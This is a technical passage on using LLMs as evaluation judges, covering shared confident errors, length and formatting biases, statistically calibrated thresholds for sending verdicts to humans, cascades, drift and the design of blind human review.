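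Judges share confident errors even more often. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and three inexpensive LLM judges grade essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already graded. On Jev's 84 most confident errors, the LLM judges repeated its wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For a second typed decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Not all of these are clear mistakes, since human raters had disagreed with each other about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors on the data sets with several raters.

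The same irrelevant features also tend to bias different judges. Lukassen and colleagues estimated how strongly each prompt tended to flip a verdict, separately for typed decision models and for the LLM judges from 2026. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.95.

### When people disagree and when the judge doesn't know

A case can be ambiguous because competent people disagree about it or because the LLM judge lacks information about how people would label it. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Having a person label the case reduces the epistemic uncertainty but doesn't resolve disagreement among people.

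Simulated annotators capture at least some of the disagreement among humans. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments per item. On average, 90% of people agreed with the majority on items the judge had decided itself, compared with 82% on items where it had abstained. A single reviewer can't settle items on which reviewers disagree (see the later section on running the review).

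Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tried to separate the two kinds. In his model the judge doesn't give one verdict but predicts how a pool of experts would divide among the possible labels. Let *p* be the true division, *m* the current best estimate of it, *c* the labels collected so far, and *y* the next label. The total uncertainty, *H*(*m*), splits in two:

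$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p) \mid c] + I(y; p \mid c)$$

The first term is the expected disagreement among the experts. The second, the epistemic part, is how much one more label would reveal about the pool.

To calculate total uncertainty and its epistemic part, the model counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of labels, which Lail calls trust, and adds the human labels. Suppose the judge predicts an even split between two options, and its prediction counts as five labels. With no human labels, total uncertainty is 0.693 and the epistemic part is 0.090. For a second item with the same prediction and ten human labels split five to five, the total is still 0.693, but the epistemic part is only 0.032. Ranking by total uncertainty treats the two items equally, although a new label is much more useful for the first.

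The true division of opinion in a real pool is unknown, so Lail began with 500 three-sided dice whose biases he had set. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The descriptions ranged from no information to almost complete information, with intermediate ones such as a remark that the die was weighted. Up to ten actual rolls served as the labels.

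The two estimates measured different things, as intended. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and 0.08 with the true unpredictability of the die. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the unpredictability. Total uncertainty tracked the error nearly as well as the epistemic estimate did (0.57), because this judge predicted equal chances whenever it had no information.

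Stated confidence did not predict error, which was measured as the total distance between the predicted and true probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Description of the die | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

*The paper gives two values for the directional tier, 0.34 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix.*

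The judge was most confident when it had no information and had little confidence in its almost perfect predictions. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a correlation of 0.22). Sending humans the cases where the judge was least confident did no better than choosing cases at random.

The second test used real disagreement from ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people labelled whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Lail gave the model between zero and ten of those labels per pair, let each rule choose 10% of the pairs for further labelling, and measured how much error the new labels removed.

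| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But labelling the items with the fewest labels did about as well, and the difference of 0.7 is well within the noise. This is because the judge was about equally unfamiliar with every pair, so the pairs differed almost only in how many labels they had.

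Lail had planned to judge the method by a slightly different ranking, which removed 12.7 units and had an inconclusive advantage over total uncertainty. The method also may not help an evaluator who is just starting and has no labels on any item, because its advantage in Lail's simulations was exactly zero when trust and label counts were equal. For now, the experiment supports the modest rule that evaluators shouldn't keep buying labels for items that people have already labelled several times, however divided the labels are.

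### How confident bias escapes review

All of these signals detect some form of uncertainty, but a systematically biased judge may show none. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that averaging repeated trials removes a judge's random instability but not its systematic bias.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, one written more elaborately, and it chose the elaborate one in 100% of cases. It also chose the markdown version in 100% of the pairs that differed in formatting. A filter that selects cases for human review by looking for inconsistent verdicts would miss these biases, because the judge gives the same verdict however often the evaluator asks.

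The researchers also tested how this affects a ranking. They built sets of 30 answers, exactly five of them entirely correct, and added authoritative-sounding but empty phrases to some answers regardless of quality. Five cheaper judges, including GPT-4o-mini, placed only 50% to 80% of the correct answers in their top five, and more comparisons didn't help. Presenting each pair in both orders and taking the majority verdict didn't help either, leaving the share at 61%. Most of the frontier models made no such errors, though the researchers tested some of them on only one or two sets.

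Few studies measure how many biased verdicts an uncertainty filter would catch. Lukassen and colleagues come closest for a range of biases. They recorded the confidence of typed decision models on each original pair, then added an irrelevant feature. Pooled across ten of their twelve tests, 30% of verdicts with confidence below 0.6 flipped, compared with only 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip. So for most biases, low-confidence verdicts are the most likely to flip, and a filter would probably send those to a person anyway.

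The two exceptions were rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone and adding an invented citation to it, which flipped confident verdicts too. The emotional rewrite cut the typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Good calibration did not protect models from bias either. The model D1 had one of the lowest calibration errors on everyday user questions (0.07) but was more biased on average than Solar Decide, which had the highest (0.25).

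These figures may make filters look better than they are. They use the judge's confidence on the original pair, but in practice the evaluator sees only the pair with the misleading feature, where the judge may be confident in the wrong answer. Li and colleagues measured confidence on the misleading pairs themselves. Jev's confidence predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.84 when the two answers had the same style, but only 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The filter still worked on these more difficult pairs, but less well, and they were also the pairs where Jev made many more mistakes than GPT-6.

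Position bias is much easier to catch. Jev changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs when the answers switched places, and its confidence was 0.9 or higher in only 3 of those cases. An evaluator who tests a filter only against position bias will therefore overestimate how well it works.

Reviewers can't rely on the judge's explanations to find biased verdicts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950) in its prompts. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on everyday questions by 30 percentage points towards the answer marked as new, but the explanations never mentioned the labels.

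*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) draws the same distinction among methods with statistical guarantees. Some limit the uncertainty of single verdicts, others limit the effect of a bias on a whole batch, and an evaluator may need both kinds.

### Reviewing verdicts the judge is sure about

Some of the reviewers' time should therefore go to cases that no uncertainty signal selects.

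**Random audits.** The evaluator has people judge a random sample of the cases that the LLM judge would otherwise decide alone. If 5% of the judge's verdicts on these cases are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Finding a bias takes a larger sample, because the evaluator has to see what the errors have in common. A sample of 200 would contain about ten errors. If nine of the ten favoured the longer answer, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because errors that were equally likely to favour long and short answers would produce at least nine only about 1% of the time. The evaluator can also use the sample to estimate how accurate the unreviewed verdicts are, which they need to set a threshold.

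A random sample can still miss a bias that affects only one small topic. For example, Yue and Vance studied a judge that was biased against questions about capitals of former states, and it would probably pass an audit of 200 mixed questions. Drawing a few items from every topic reduces this risk.

A program can count the words, headings and citations in each answer without running the judge. The evaluator can then send pairs to human reviewers when these counts differ widely, particularly if the judge has chosen the answer that its known bias would favour. Simulated annotators don't replace this check. In tests by Jung and colleagues, the pairs on which the judge abstained had almost the same length ratio as the rest (0.242 and 0.245).

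How much a length flag helps depends on the material. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge all 419 pairs in LLMBar. In one of the subsets designed to mislead judges, it preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although the longer answer was better in only 13%. At least two thirds of its verdicts for the longer answer must have been wrong, so they would be worth reviewing. In the subset of ordinary pairs, the judge preferred the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was better 56% of the time. The flag would mostly have sent reviewers correct verdicts in that subset.

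The flag also has to match the judge's own bias. The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize padding and invented citations, so the verdicts to flag are those where the judge rejected the longer answer or the one with references. A rule written for GPT-4o-mini would flag the wrong half of these judges' pairs.

A person should decide every critical case, meaning one where a wrong verdict would be costly, however confident the judge is. If reviewers are reliable, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong verdict times the cost of that verdict exceeds the cost of the review. In the study by Li and colleagues, Jev was right on 94.7% of the items where its confidence was at least 0.9, so it was wrong on about one in nineteen. At that rate, reviewing even these confident verdicts is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about nineteen times as much as the review.

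The evaluator should define these cases in advance, by topic or by what depends on the verdict, rather than by anything in the judge's output. Verdicts on medical or safety advice are obvious candidates. Others depend on how the evaluator will use the results. If the aim is to keep the five best of thirty answers, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a ranking mistake changes the outcome only if it moves an answer into or out of the top five, for example by swapping the fifth and sixth places.

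## Setting the threshold for sending a case to a human

A confidence signal ranks an LLM judge's verdicts from most to least certain, but the evaluator still has to choose the threshold below which a person takes over. Most judges are overconfident, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the accepted verdicts are 90% accurate. When Jung and colleagues accepted GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on summaries only at a confidence of 0.9 or more, those verdicts reached 90% agreement with people in 42% of 1,000 trials. The evaluator can instead derive the threshold from items that people have already labelled.

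### Deriving the threshold from human labels

In selective evaluation, the judge decides an item only if its confidence *c*(*x*) reaches a threshold λ, and otherwise abstains. The share of items it decides is its coverage. The evaluator first chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with humans among the accepted verdicts, and δ, the acceptable risk of ending up with a threshold that exceeds this rate. The method of Jung and colleagues then finds a λ for which the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

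$$P(\text{judge agrees with humans} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

It needs a calibration set, which is a random sample of the items to be judged, labelled by people and kept out of the judge's training. If several people label an item, their majority verdict counts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the judge on the calibration set and record each verdict and its confidence.
2. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the *n* items it accepts and the *k* accepted items on which the judge disagrees with the human label.
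3. Calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement.
4. If the bound is no higher than α, loosen the threshold slightly and repeat. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The bound comes from the binomial distribution:

$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the highest true disagreement rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer disagreements is at least δ.

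Suppose α and δ are both 10%, and the judge disagrees with the human labels on 12 of the 200 items that a threshold accepts. The observed rate is 6% and the bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is only 8%, but the bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails. More labels would narrow the gap between the observed rate and the bound. With 40 disagreements in 500 accepted items, the observed rate is still 8%, but the bound is 9.8%, so the threshold passes.

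An evaluator who tests the thresholds in a fixed order goes wrong only by passing the first one whose true rate is above the target, and the chance of that is at most δ. Testing fifty thresholds separately and keeping the loosest one that passed would instead give fifty chances of a lucky result. The first threshold must not be too strict, because with fewer than 22 accepted items, the bound is above 10% even if the judge agrees with people on all of them, and the procedure would stop at once.

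### Results with judges from 2023 and 2024

Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, with 500 calibration items and a target of 90% agreement.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
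| Three judges, upper bound below 10% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method also used the calibration set but relied on the observed rate, and it missed the target in more than half of the runs. Using the upper bound instead nearly doubled the share of runs that met the target, with almost the same coverage.

The last row shows a cascade, in which a cheap judge evaluates each item first and escalates it to a stronger judge when its confidence is too low. The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, in that order. The evaluator sets each judge's threshold on the calibration items that the earlier judges escalated, and divides δ by the number of judges. With three judges, each threshold has a 3.3% risk of being too loose, so the total risk stays within 10%. People would decide the 44% of summaries on which GPT-4 Turbo also abstained.

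On ChatArena, a set of real user questions with pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every pair. The cascade exceeded 80% agreement on the 79.1% of pairs it judged (its coverage), and the two cheaper judges made 88.1% of its decisions. Much of the saving depends on how the judges' confidence is estimated. With a target of 85% agreement, using five simulated annotators per judge instead of one raised coverage only from 60.9% to 63.2%, but raised the cost from 0.66 to 2.85 times that of running GPT-4 Turbo once over the data.

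These judges are now obsolete, so their coverage figures are mainly of historical interest, but the procedure works with any judge that gives a usable confidence score. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) keeps the exact binomial bound but adds a second kind of evaluation for uncertain items before the judge abstains, which increased coverage without weakening the guarantee.

### SCOPE and guarantees on average

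SCOPE, the method of Badshah and colleagues, uses a more permissive test. Let *s*ᵢ be the judge's uncertainty about calibration item *i*, and let *E*ᵢ be 1 if its verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right. SCOPE picks the loosest threshold for which:

$$\sum_{i:\, s_i \le \lambda} (E_i - \alpha) \le -1$$

With α at 10%, each accepted verdict subtracts 0.1 from the sum if it is correct and adds 0.9 if it is wrong. For 16 errors in 200 accepted verdicts, the sum is −4, so SCOPE accepts the threshold that the binomial bound rejected. SCOPE would accept up to 19 errors, compared with 14 for the bound.

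SCOPE's guarantee is also weaker. It aims to keep the error rate at or below α on average over many possible calibration sets, while the method of Jung and colleagues limits the risk for the one set the evaluator has. With Skywork-Critic, a judge fine-tuned for pairwise comparison, SCOPE's error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so many individual runs must have exceeded the 10% target.

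Even the average isn't fully guaranteed, because the published proof has a gap. It assumes that the chosen threshold performs equally well, on average, on new items and on the calibration items used to choose it. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of items regardless of its confidence. Its ten most confident calibration verdicts have a 28% chance of all being correct, and ten correct verdicts are enough for SCOPE to accept a threshold. The accepted verdicts on new items would still be wrong 12% of the time.

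SCOPE met its target in the experiments, where confidence was informative. Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters on three benchmarks, and the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark. Coverage ranged from 25% to 54% on MT-Bench, from 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena, and from 59% to 98% on RewardBench. On the harder JudgeBench, two of these judges decided only 2% and 11% of the pairs, so people would have had to review nearly all of them.

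About 200 calibration labels gave most of the coverage that 1,000 did, but the quality of the labels mattered more than the number. Randomly flipping 10% of them reduced the coverage of Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench from 93% to 14%. A judge can't show 90% agreement with labels that are wrong 10% of the time, so careless labelling leads to more human review later.

### Escalating to a stronger judge first

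Li and colleagues tested a cascade of two models in September 2026. Jev, the typed decision model, judges each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 Astra decides the pairs where Jev's average confidence is below a threshold. Jev costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra costs about $12, so the cascade saves money on almost every pair that Jev can settle.

The researchers set the threshold at 0.9 using 96 pairs, then tested it on 1,610 others. The cascade was right on 93.4% of them, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone and 90.9% for Jev alone, and cost 41% as much as GPT-6. It escalated 25% of the RewardBench pairs and 65% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. It can beat GPT-6 because Jev is sometimes confident and right where GPT-6 is wrong.

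Their rule compares the cascade with the stronger judge instead of aiming for a fixed level of agreement with people. For each labelled item, let *d* be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator picks the loosest threshold at which the cascade probably loses no more than two points of accuracy:

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean of *d*, $s_d$ is its standard deviation and *n* is the number of labelled items. Thresholds chosen by the mean alone lost more than two points in 40% to 50% of repeated draws from the data. As with the summaries, adding the margin for uncertainty helped a lot, and with about 100 labels such losses happened much less often, in about 5% of draws.

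In a live test on two new sets of difficult questions, Li and colleagues chose the threshold for each set using 100 labels from that set. On the remaining 570 pairs, the cascade and GPT-6 were each right 90.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for Jev alone. The cascade escalated 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

This cascade ends with GPT-6, so a mistake that both judges make goes uncorrected. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was also wrong on 15 of Jev's 75 errors. An evaluator could add a human stage by calibrating a second threshold for GPT-6 on the pairs that Jev escalates, but Li and colleagues did not test this. GPT-6's confidence looks suitable for this because it separated right verdicts from wrong ones at least as well as Jev's did. On JudgeBench, its AUROC was 0.907, against 0.745 for Jev.

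### Working to a review budget

Many organizations know how many items they can review but have no target error rate. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this situation at the online retailer Wayfair. The system checks whether a product photo meets the eleven rules for a listing's main image. The model judges photos rather than another model's answers, but the problem of when to involve a person is the same.

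Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite can check each photo with or without reasoning. A small router, trained on 6,550 human-labelled examples, predicts the chance that each mode will be right and the chance that both will be wrong. It sends the photo to a person if both modes are likely to be wrong or if neither has a good chance of being right. Otherwise, it uses the reasoning mode only where the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra cost. The researchers tuned the thresholds for human review on separate data and capped review at 20% of items.

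The system sent 21.7% of 1,405 test photos to people and was right on 82.8% overall, counting every reviewed photo as correct. On the photos the model decided itself, its accuracy was about 78%, compared with 68% to 69% when either mode alone decided every photo. The router picked out difficult cases, since both modes failed on 51% of the photos it sent to people and on about 13% of the rest.

A simpler rule based on the model's stated confidence did almost as well, with 82.0% accuracy when 20.0% of cases went to human review. The trained router's main advantage was using fewer reasoning tokens. Its predictions for individual rules were also useful for improving those rules. Joint failures occurred only on the five subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the photo, and never on the six objective ones.

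A budget for human review does not limit the error rate. If the photos became harder, the system could make more mistakes while staying within its budget, or it could exceed the budget, as it did slightly on the test set. An evaluator who needs a reliable error rate has to let the amount of human review vary.

### Errors the average can hide

Jung and colleagues' guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts as a whole, so the errors may be concentrated in one kind of item. Suppose a judge decides 1,000 pairs and in 100 of them picks an answer much more elaborate than the other. If it is wrong on half of those 100 and on 5% of the rest, its overall error rate is 9.5%, which meets a 10% target. The bias would still distort any comparison between a model that writes elaborate answers and one that doesn't.

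Jev's results show this with a real judge. Among Jev's verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. An overall error rate would average the two.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group of items. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes group-conditional methods, which give a guarantee for each group rather than one for the whole set. The groups must be defined by features the evaluator can observe without a human label. For example, the evaluator can group pairs by whether the judge chose the longer answer, but not by whether the worse answer is longer, because identifying the worse answer requires a human label. In the resampling test by Li and colleagues, separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced the chance of losing more than two points from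 about 5% to 0.6%.

Separate thresholds require more labelling, because each group needs its own calibration items. With 50 accepted items in a group and both α and δ at 10%, the binomial test allows only one disagreement. It makes sense to set separate thresholds only for the two or three largest biases found in the audit.

The guarantee is also limited to agreement with the people who labelled the calibration set. If they prefer longer answers regardless of quality, a judge with the same preference will pass.

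### When the items change

All of these thresholds rely on new items resembling the calibration set. Badshah and colleagues tested thresholds on benchmarks other than the ones used to set them, with a target error rate of 10%. Thresholds set on RewardBench gave error rates of 15% to 20% on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which are harder. Thresholds set on those two benchmarks were stricter than necessary for RewardBench, with error rates of 4% to 7%.

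A threshold may still work after a smaller change, such as judging different models. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of models and tested it on other models' answers to similar questions. It still met each target in more than 90% of runs, though coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. An evaluator can therefore probably add a new model to a comparison without recalibrating, but a new type of question needs new labels.

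Items can also change gradually. *PromptOps* (2026) calls it judge drift when a fixed judge comes to agree less with people as user behaviour, policies or the mix of cases changes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system that checks for drift every week. People label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer products, and the developers compare both the judge and each rater with the majority verdict. Disagreement among the raters shows how much agreement the developers can reasonably expect from the judge.

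A sample like this is good for detecting problems, but it over-represents new products, so an evaluator shouldn't use it to set a threshold without correcting for the imbalance. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests tracking the thresholds over a moving window of recent items and recalibrating when they shift too far. The calculation takes little compute because it involves no training, but it requires recent human labels.

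### When the judge changes

A threshold is valid only for the judge and prompt used to set it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examined a system that selected the top 30% of proposals by score. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the selected proposals, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score. The system kept producing results, so nothing would have alerted its operators.

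Providers can also update a model without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a set of anchor items whose content and human labels never change. The evaluator runs the judge on them regularly, and if the scores shift, the judge must have changed. If agreement falls on new items while the anchor scores stay stable, the new items are the more likely cause.

Debiasing fine-tuning can change the judge's confidence scores as well as its verdicts, so the old threshold no longer applies, even if the new judge is more accurate. The evaluator can recalibrate without new labels by running the new judge on the old calibration set, provided that none of that set was in the training data. But if the evaluator tries ten fine-tuned versions and keeps the one with the highest coverage, each version is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck. The evaluator should then either calibrate the chosen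 version on a fresh set or test each version using δ/10 in place of δ.

Wayfair's router has the same limitation. Lyu and colleagues recommend generating new predictions and recalibrating or retraining the router for every new pair of models.

### Limiting the effect of bias directly

Selective evaluation limits how often a judge is wrong, whatever the reason. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* instead tries to limit how far a bias can move the scores. Let *f*(*D*) be the judge's scores for a batch of answers *D*, and let *D*′ be the same batch after a random irrelevant change to one item, such as new formatting. The judge's sensitivity is the typical size of the resulting change:

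$$\Delta^* = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(D) - f(D')\rVert^2}$$

The method shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The adjusted scores *M* then satisfy:

$$P\big(\lVert M(D) - M(D')\rVert > \tau\big) \le \delta$$

With a tolerance τ of 0.5 points and a δ of 1%, the sensitivity must be below 0.035. If reformatting an answer typically moves its score by 0.35 points, the method has to shrink the differences between scores about tenfold.

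The guarantee applies to every item, requires no human labels, and works for single scores as well as comparisons. It does not cover accuracy or agreement with people. It holds only for the batch tested, and only for the kinds of change the evaluator tested and any unknown bias whose effect is no larger.

Its practical value for reducing bias is doubtful. The theorem sets a maximum but no minimum for the noise, so the guarantee would hold with almost no noise, and any reduction in sensitivity comes from shrinking the scores. Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so an answer that ranked first because of its headings would still rank first, though by a smaller margin.

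The experiments don't show whether the adjusted rankings are more accurate than the originals. With four older judges on 500 questions from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the adjusted rankings had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the originals. But the original rankings included the bias, so showing an improvement would require a comparison with human rankings. If a bias affects a recognizable group of items, a separate threshold for that group is a more direct safeguard, because it sends the doubtful verdicts to a human reviewer who can overturn them.

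## Running the human review so that it adds independent judgment

Human reviewers can correct a biased verdict only if they form their own judgment. Whether they do depends largely on what the evaluator decides in advance: who reviews, what they see, how many people judge each item, whether they can answer "no clear winner", and who settles disagreements.

### Who reviews

Reviewers need enough knowledge to check the answers, and some questions require more than others, even within one field. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, wrote 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and gave 60 of the harder ones to an adult with no background in finance or law. Given the relevant passage, this person correctly answered all 11 questions about what a rule meant but only 9 of the 16 that needed a calculation. An automatic text match scored the answers and may have rejected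 some correct figures because of their format. Still, a reviewer who can judge answers about a filing deadline may not be able to check a calculation of a bank's maximum dividend.

Reviewers should be free to use reference works, calculators and code, but not an LLM, which may share the judge's bias. Li and colleagues set this rule for the person who reviewed Jev's disputed verdicts. The evaluator should also hide the models' names, so that nobody favours the one their team hopes to release.

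### Correcting the judge's verdict

The quickest way to run the review is to show reviewers the judge's verdict and let them change it if it looks wrong. This risks anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) measured anchoring in experts who marked the topics in transcripts. Their annotations agreed with an LLM's 43.9% of the time on average when they worked without help, and 71.5% when they saw the LLM's suggestions. Some of the increase may come from better annotations, because a suggestion can point out a topic the expert missed. But anyone who checked the LLM against the assisted annotations would think it far closer to expert opinion than it was.

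*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that LLM suggestions also anchored crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, but left open whether specialists would resist better. The experts in the topic experiment evidently didn't resist much, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports a more encouraging result. Students who labelled posts with the help of a model's suggestions didn't become more trusting of them as the work continued. One group's acceptance rate went from 73% to 72%, and another's from 68% to 69%. These steady rates don't rule out anchoring, because the students may have accepted too many suggestions from the start.

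None of these three experiments had people review an LLM judge's verdicts, so the size of the effect in that setting is uncertain. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, expect it to be serious. They describe a rubber-stamp effect, in which tired reviewers start approving the model's labels without checking them. The labels then appear to have human backing although they are mostly the model's own.

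One proposed check is borrowed from security work, where supervisors test whether guards are paying attention. The evaluator plants some wrong verdicts among the real ones, rewards reviewers for finding errors, and counts how many planted errors they miss. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the items under review and a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, 4% of the verdicts will still be wrong after the review, assuming the reviewer catches real errors at the same rate. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches 18 of them could have a true detection rate from about 70% to 97%.

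Dietz and colleagues suggest flipping verdicts at random or choosing misleading ones. Random flips are probably too easy to spot, because many will favour an obviously worse answer. The bias audit is a better source of test cases, because it contains pairs where the worse answer is longer or better formatted and the evaluator already knows which answer is better. A reviewer who approves the wrong verdict on these pairs would probably approve the judge's biased verdicts too.

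### Labelling without seeing the verdict

In a blind review, reviewers see the question and the answers but not the judge's choice, confidence or explanation, so these can't anchor them. Li and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answers and replaced item names with codes. They mixed 20 items that both judges had got right with the 163 that at least one judge had apparently got wrong, so the reviewer couldn't assume that every item contained a mistake.

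Blind review takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole comparison. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), graduate-level researchers needed 7.3 minutes on average to compare two answers from models of varied ability, and 10.4 minutes when both answers came from the same model. At the slower rate, 200 pairs would take one person about 35 hours.

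A label alone also doesn't explain the reviewer's choice. Dietz and colleagues recommend splitting a complex judgment into smaller steps and having the reviewer explain each one. When comparing two medical answers, the reviewer might check the dosage and then the warnings before choosing the better answer. If two reviewers disagree, the evaluator can see which step they disagreed on.

People also overlook things that a model would catch, so it can help to show them the model's output after they have recorded a label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did this when labelling what a text reveals about its speaker, such as their gender or diet, and an expert then settled the disagreements. On the items selected for re-examination, the labels that annotators had originally applied were usually correct, with a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine categories, but for many categories they had found only about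 half of the cases. The re-examination concentrated on disagreements, so people probably miss a smaller share of cases in general than they did on these items.

An evaluator who copies this design should keep both the first label and the revised one, but should measure the judge's accuracy against the first because the reviewer gave it independently. The same precaution applies when the second reviewer is another LLM, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) finds that earlier scores can influence model judges too.

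### Writing criteria for the judge to apply

People can also decide in advance what a good answer must contain and leave the judge to check for it. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a prototype for this. A nugget is one piece of information that an answer should include or avoid, and the work proceeds as follows:

1. An expert reads several models' answers in random order, with the names hidden, and highlights important passages or writes notes.
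2. An LLM rewrites each note as a question the judge can check, and the expert edits the wording. In one example, a note about crime and the popularity of avocados becomes a question about how global demand for avocados contributed to crime in Mexico.
3. The tool shows which answers would match the question, with quotations, so the expert can see whether the wording is too broad or too narrow.
4. The expert marks the nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
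5. The judge checks every answer against every nugget, and the expert inspects the resulting ranking.

The LLM can't anchor the expert because it never proposes what matters. The judge also has a narrower task. It only has to find a particular fact, so headings and bold type are less likely to bias it, although it can still make matching errors. The expert's work is worthwhile when an evaluator compares many models on the same questions, because the same nuggets apply to every new model's answers.

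The approach suits factual questions better than short stories, whose quality is hard to reduce to a list. The expert may also overlook something important that is missing from all the displayed answers. The paper reports no user trial of the tool, so there is no evidence yet that it produces better rankings than blind labelling.

Feng and colleagues had LLM judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced by 16.1% the judges' inconsistency when the order of the answers changed. The result gives some support to fixed criteria in general, but it doesn't show that human-written criteria are better, because the models wrote these rubrics themselves.

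Blind labelling is the safest of the three arrangements for escalated verdicts and calibration sets. Having reviewers correct the judge's verdict makes sense mainly when errors are easy to recognize and the reviewers have shown that they catch planted mistakes.

### How many reviewers, and whether they must pick a winner

One reviewer is often not enough for a close comparison. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers to 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. They gave conflicting verdicts on 14.5% of the pairs with clear differences in quality and on 33.2% of the pairs whose answers came from the same model.

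An evaluator can get a majority of three with fewer reviews by starting with two reviewers, showing them the answers in opposite orders, and calling in a third only if they disagree. If reviewers choose between two options, each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. The first two agree on 68% of items, so the evaluator needs only 2.3 reviews per item on average. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so accuracy will improve by less than this.

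A majority vote can't identify the better answer when both are equally good, so the reviewer in Li and colleagues' study could also answer that both were acceptable, that neither was, or that the better one was impossible to determine. Of the 183 final labels, 36 had no clear winner. If the reviewer had been forced to pick one, roughly a fifth of the labels would have been arbitrary, and an evaluator who trained or tested a judge on them would have been treating guesses as correct answers.

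Li and colleagues counted these verdicts together, but an evaluator should treat them differently. If both answers are acceptable, the right label is a tie. If a reviewer can't tell which is better, the item should go to someone with more expertise.

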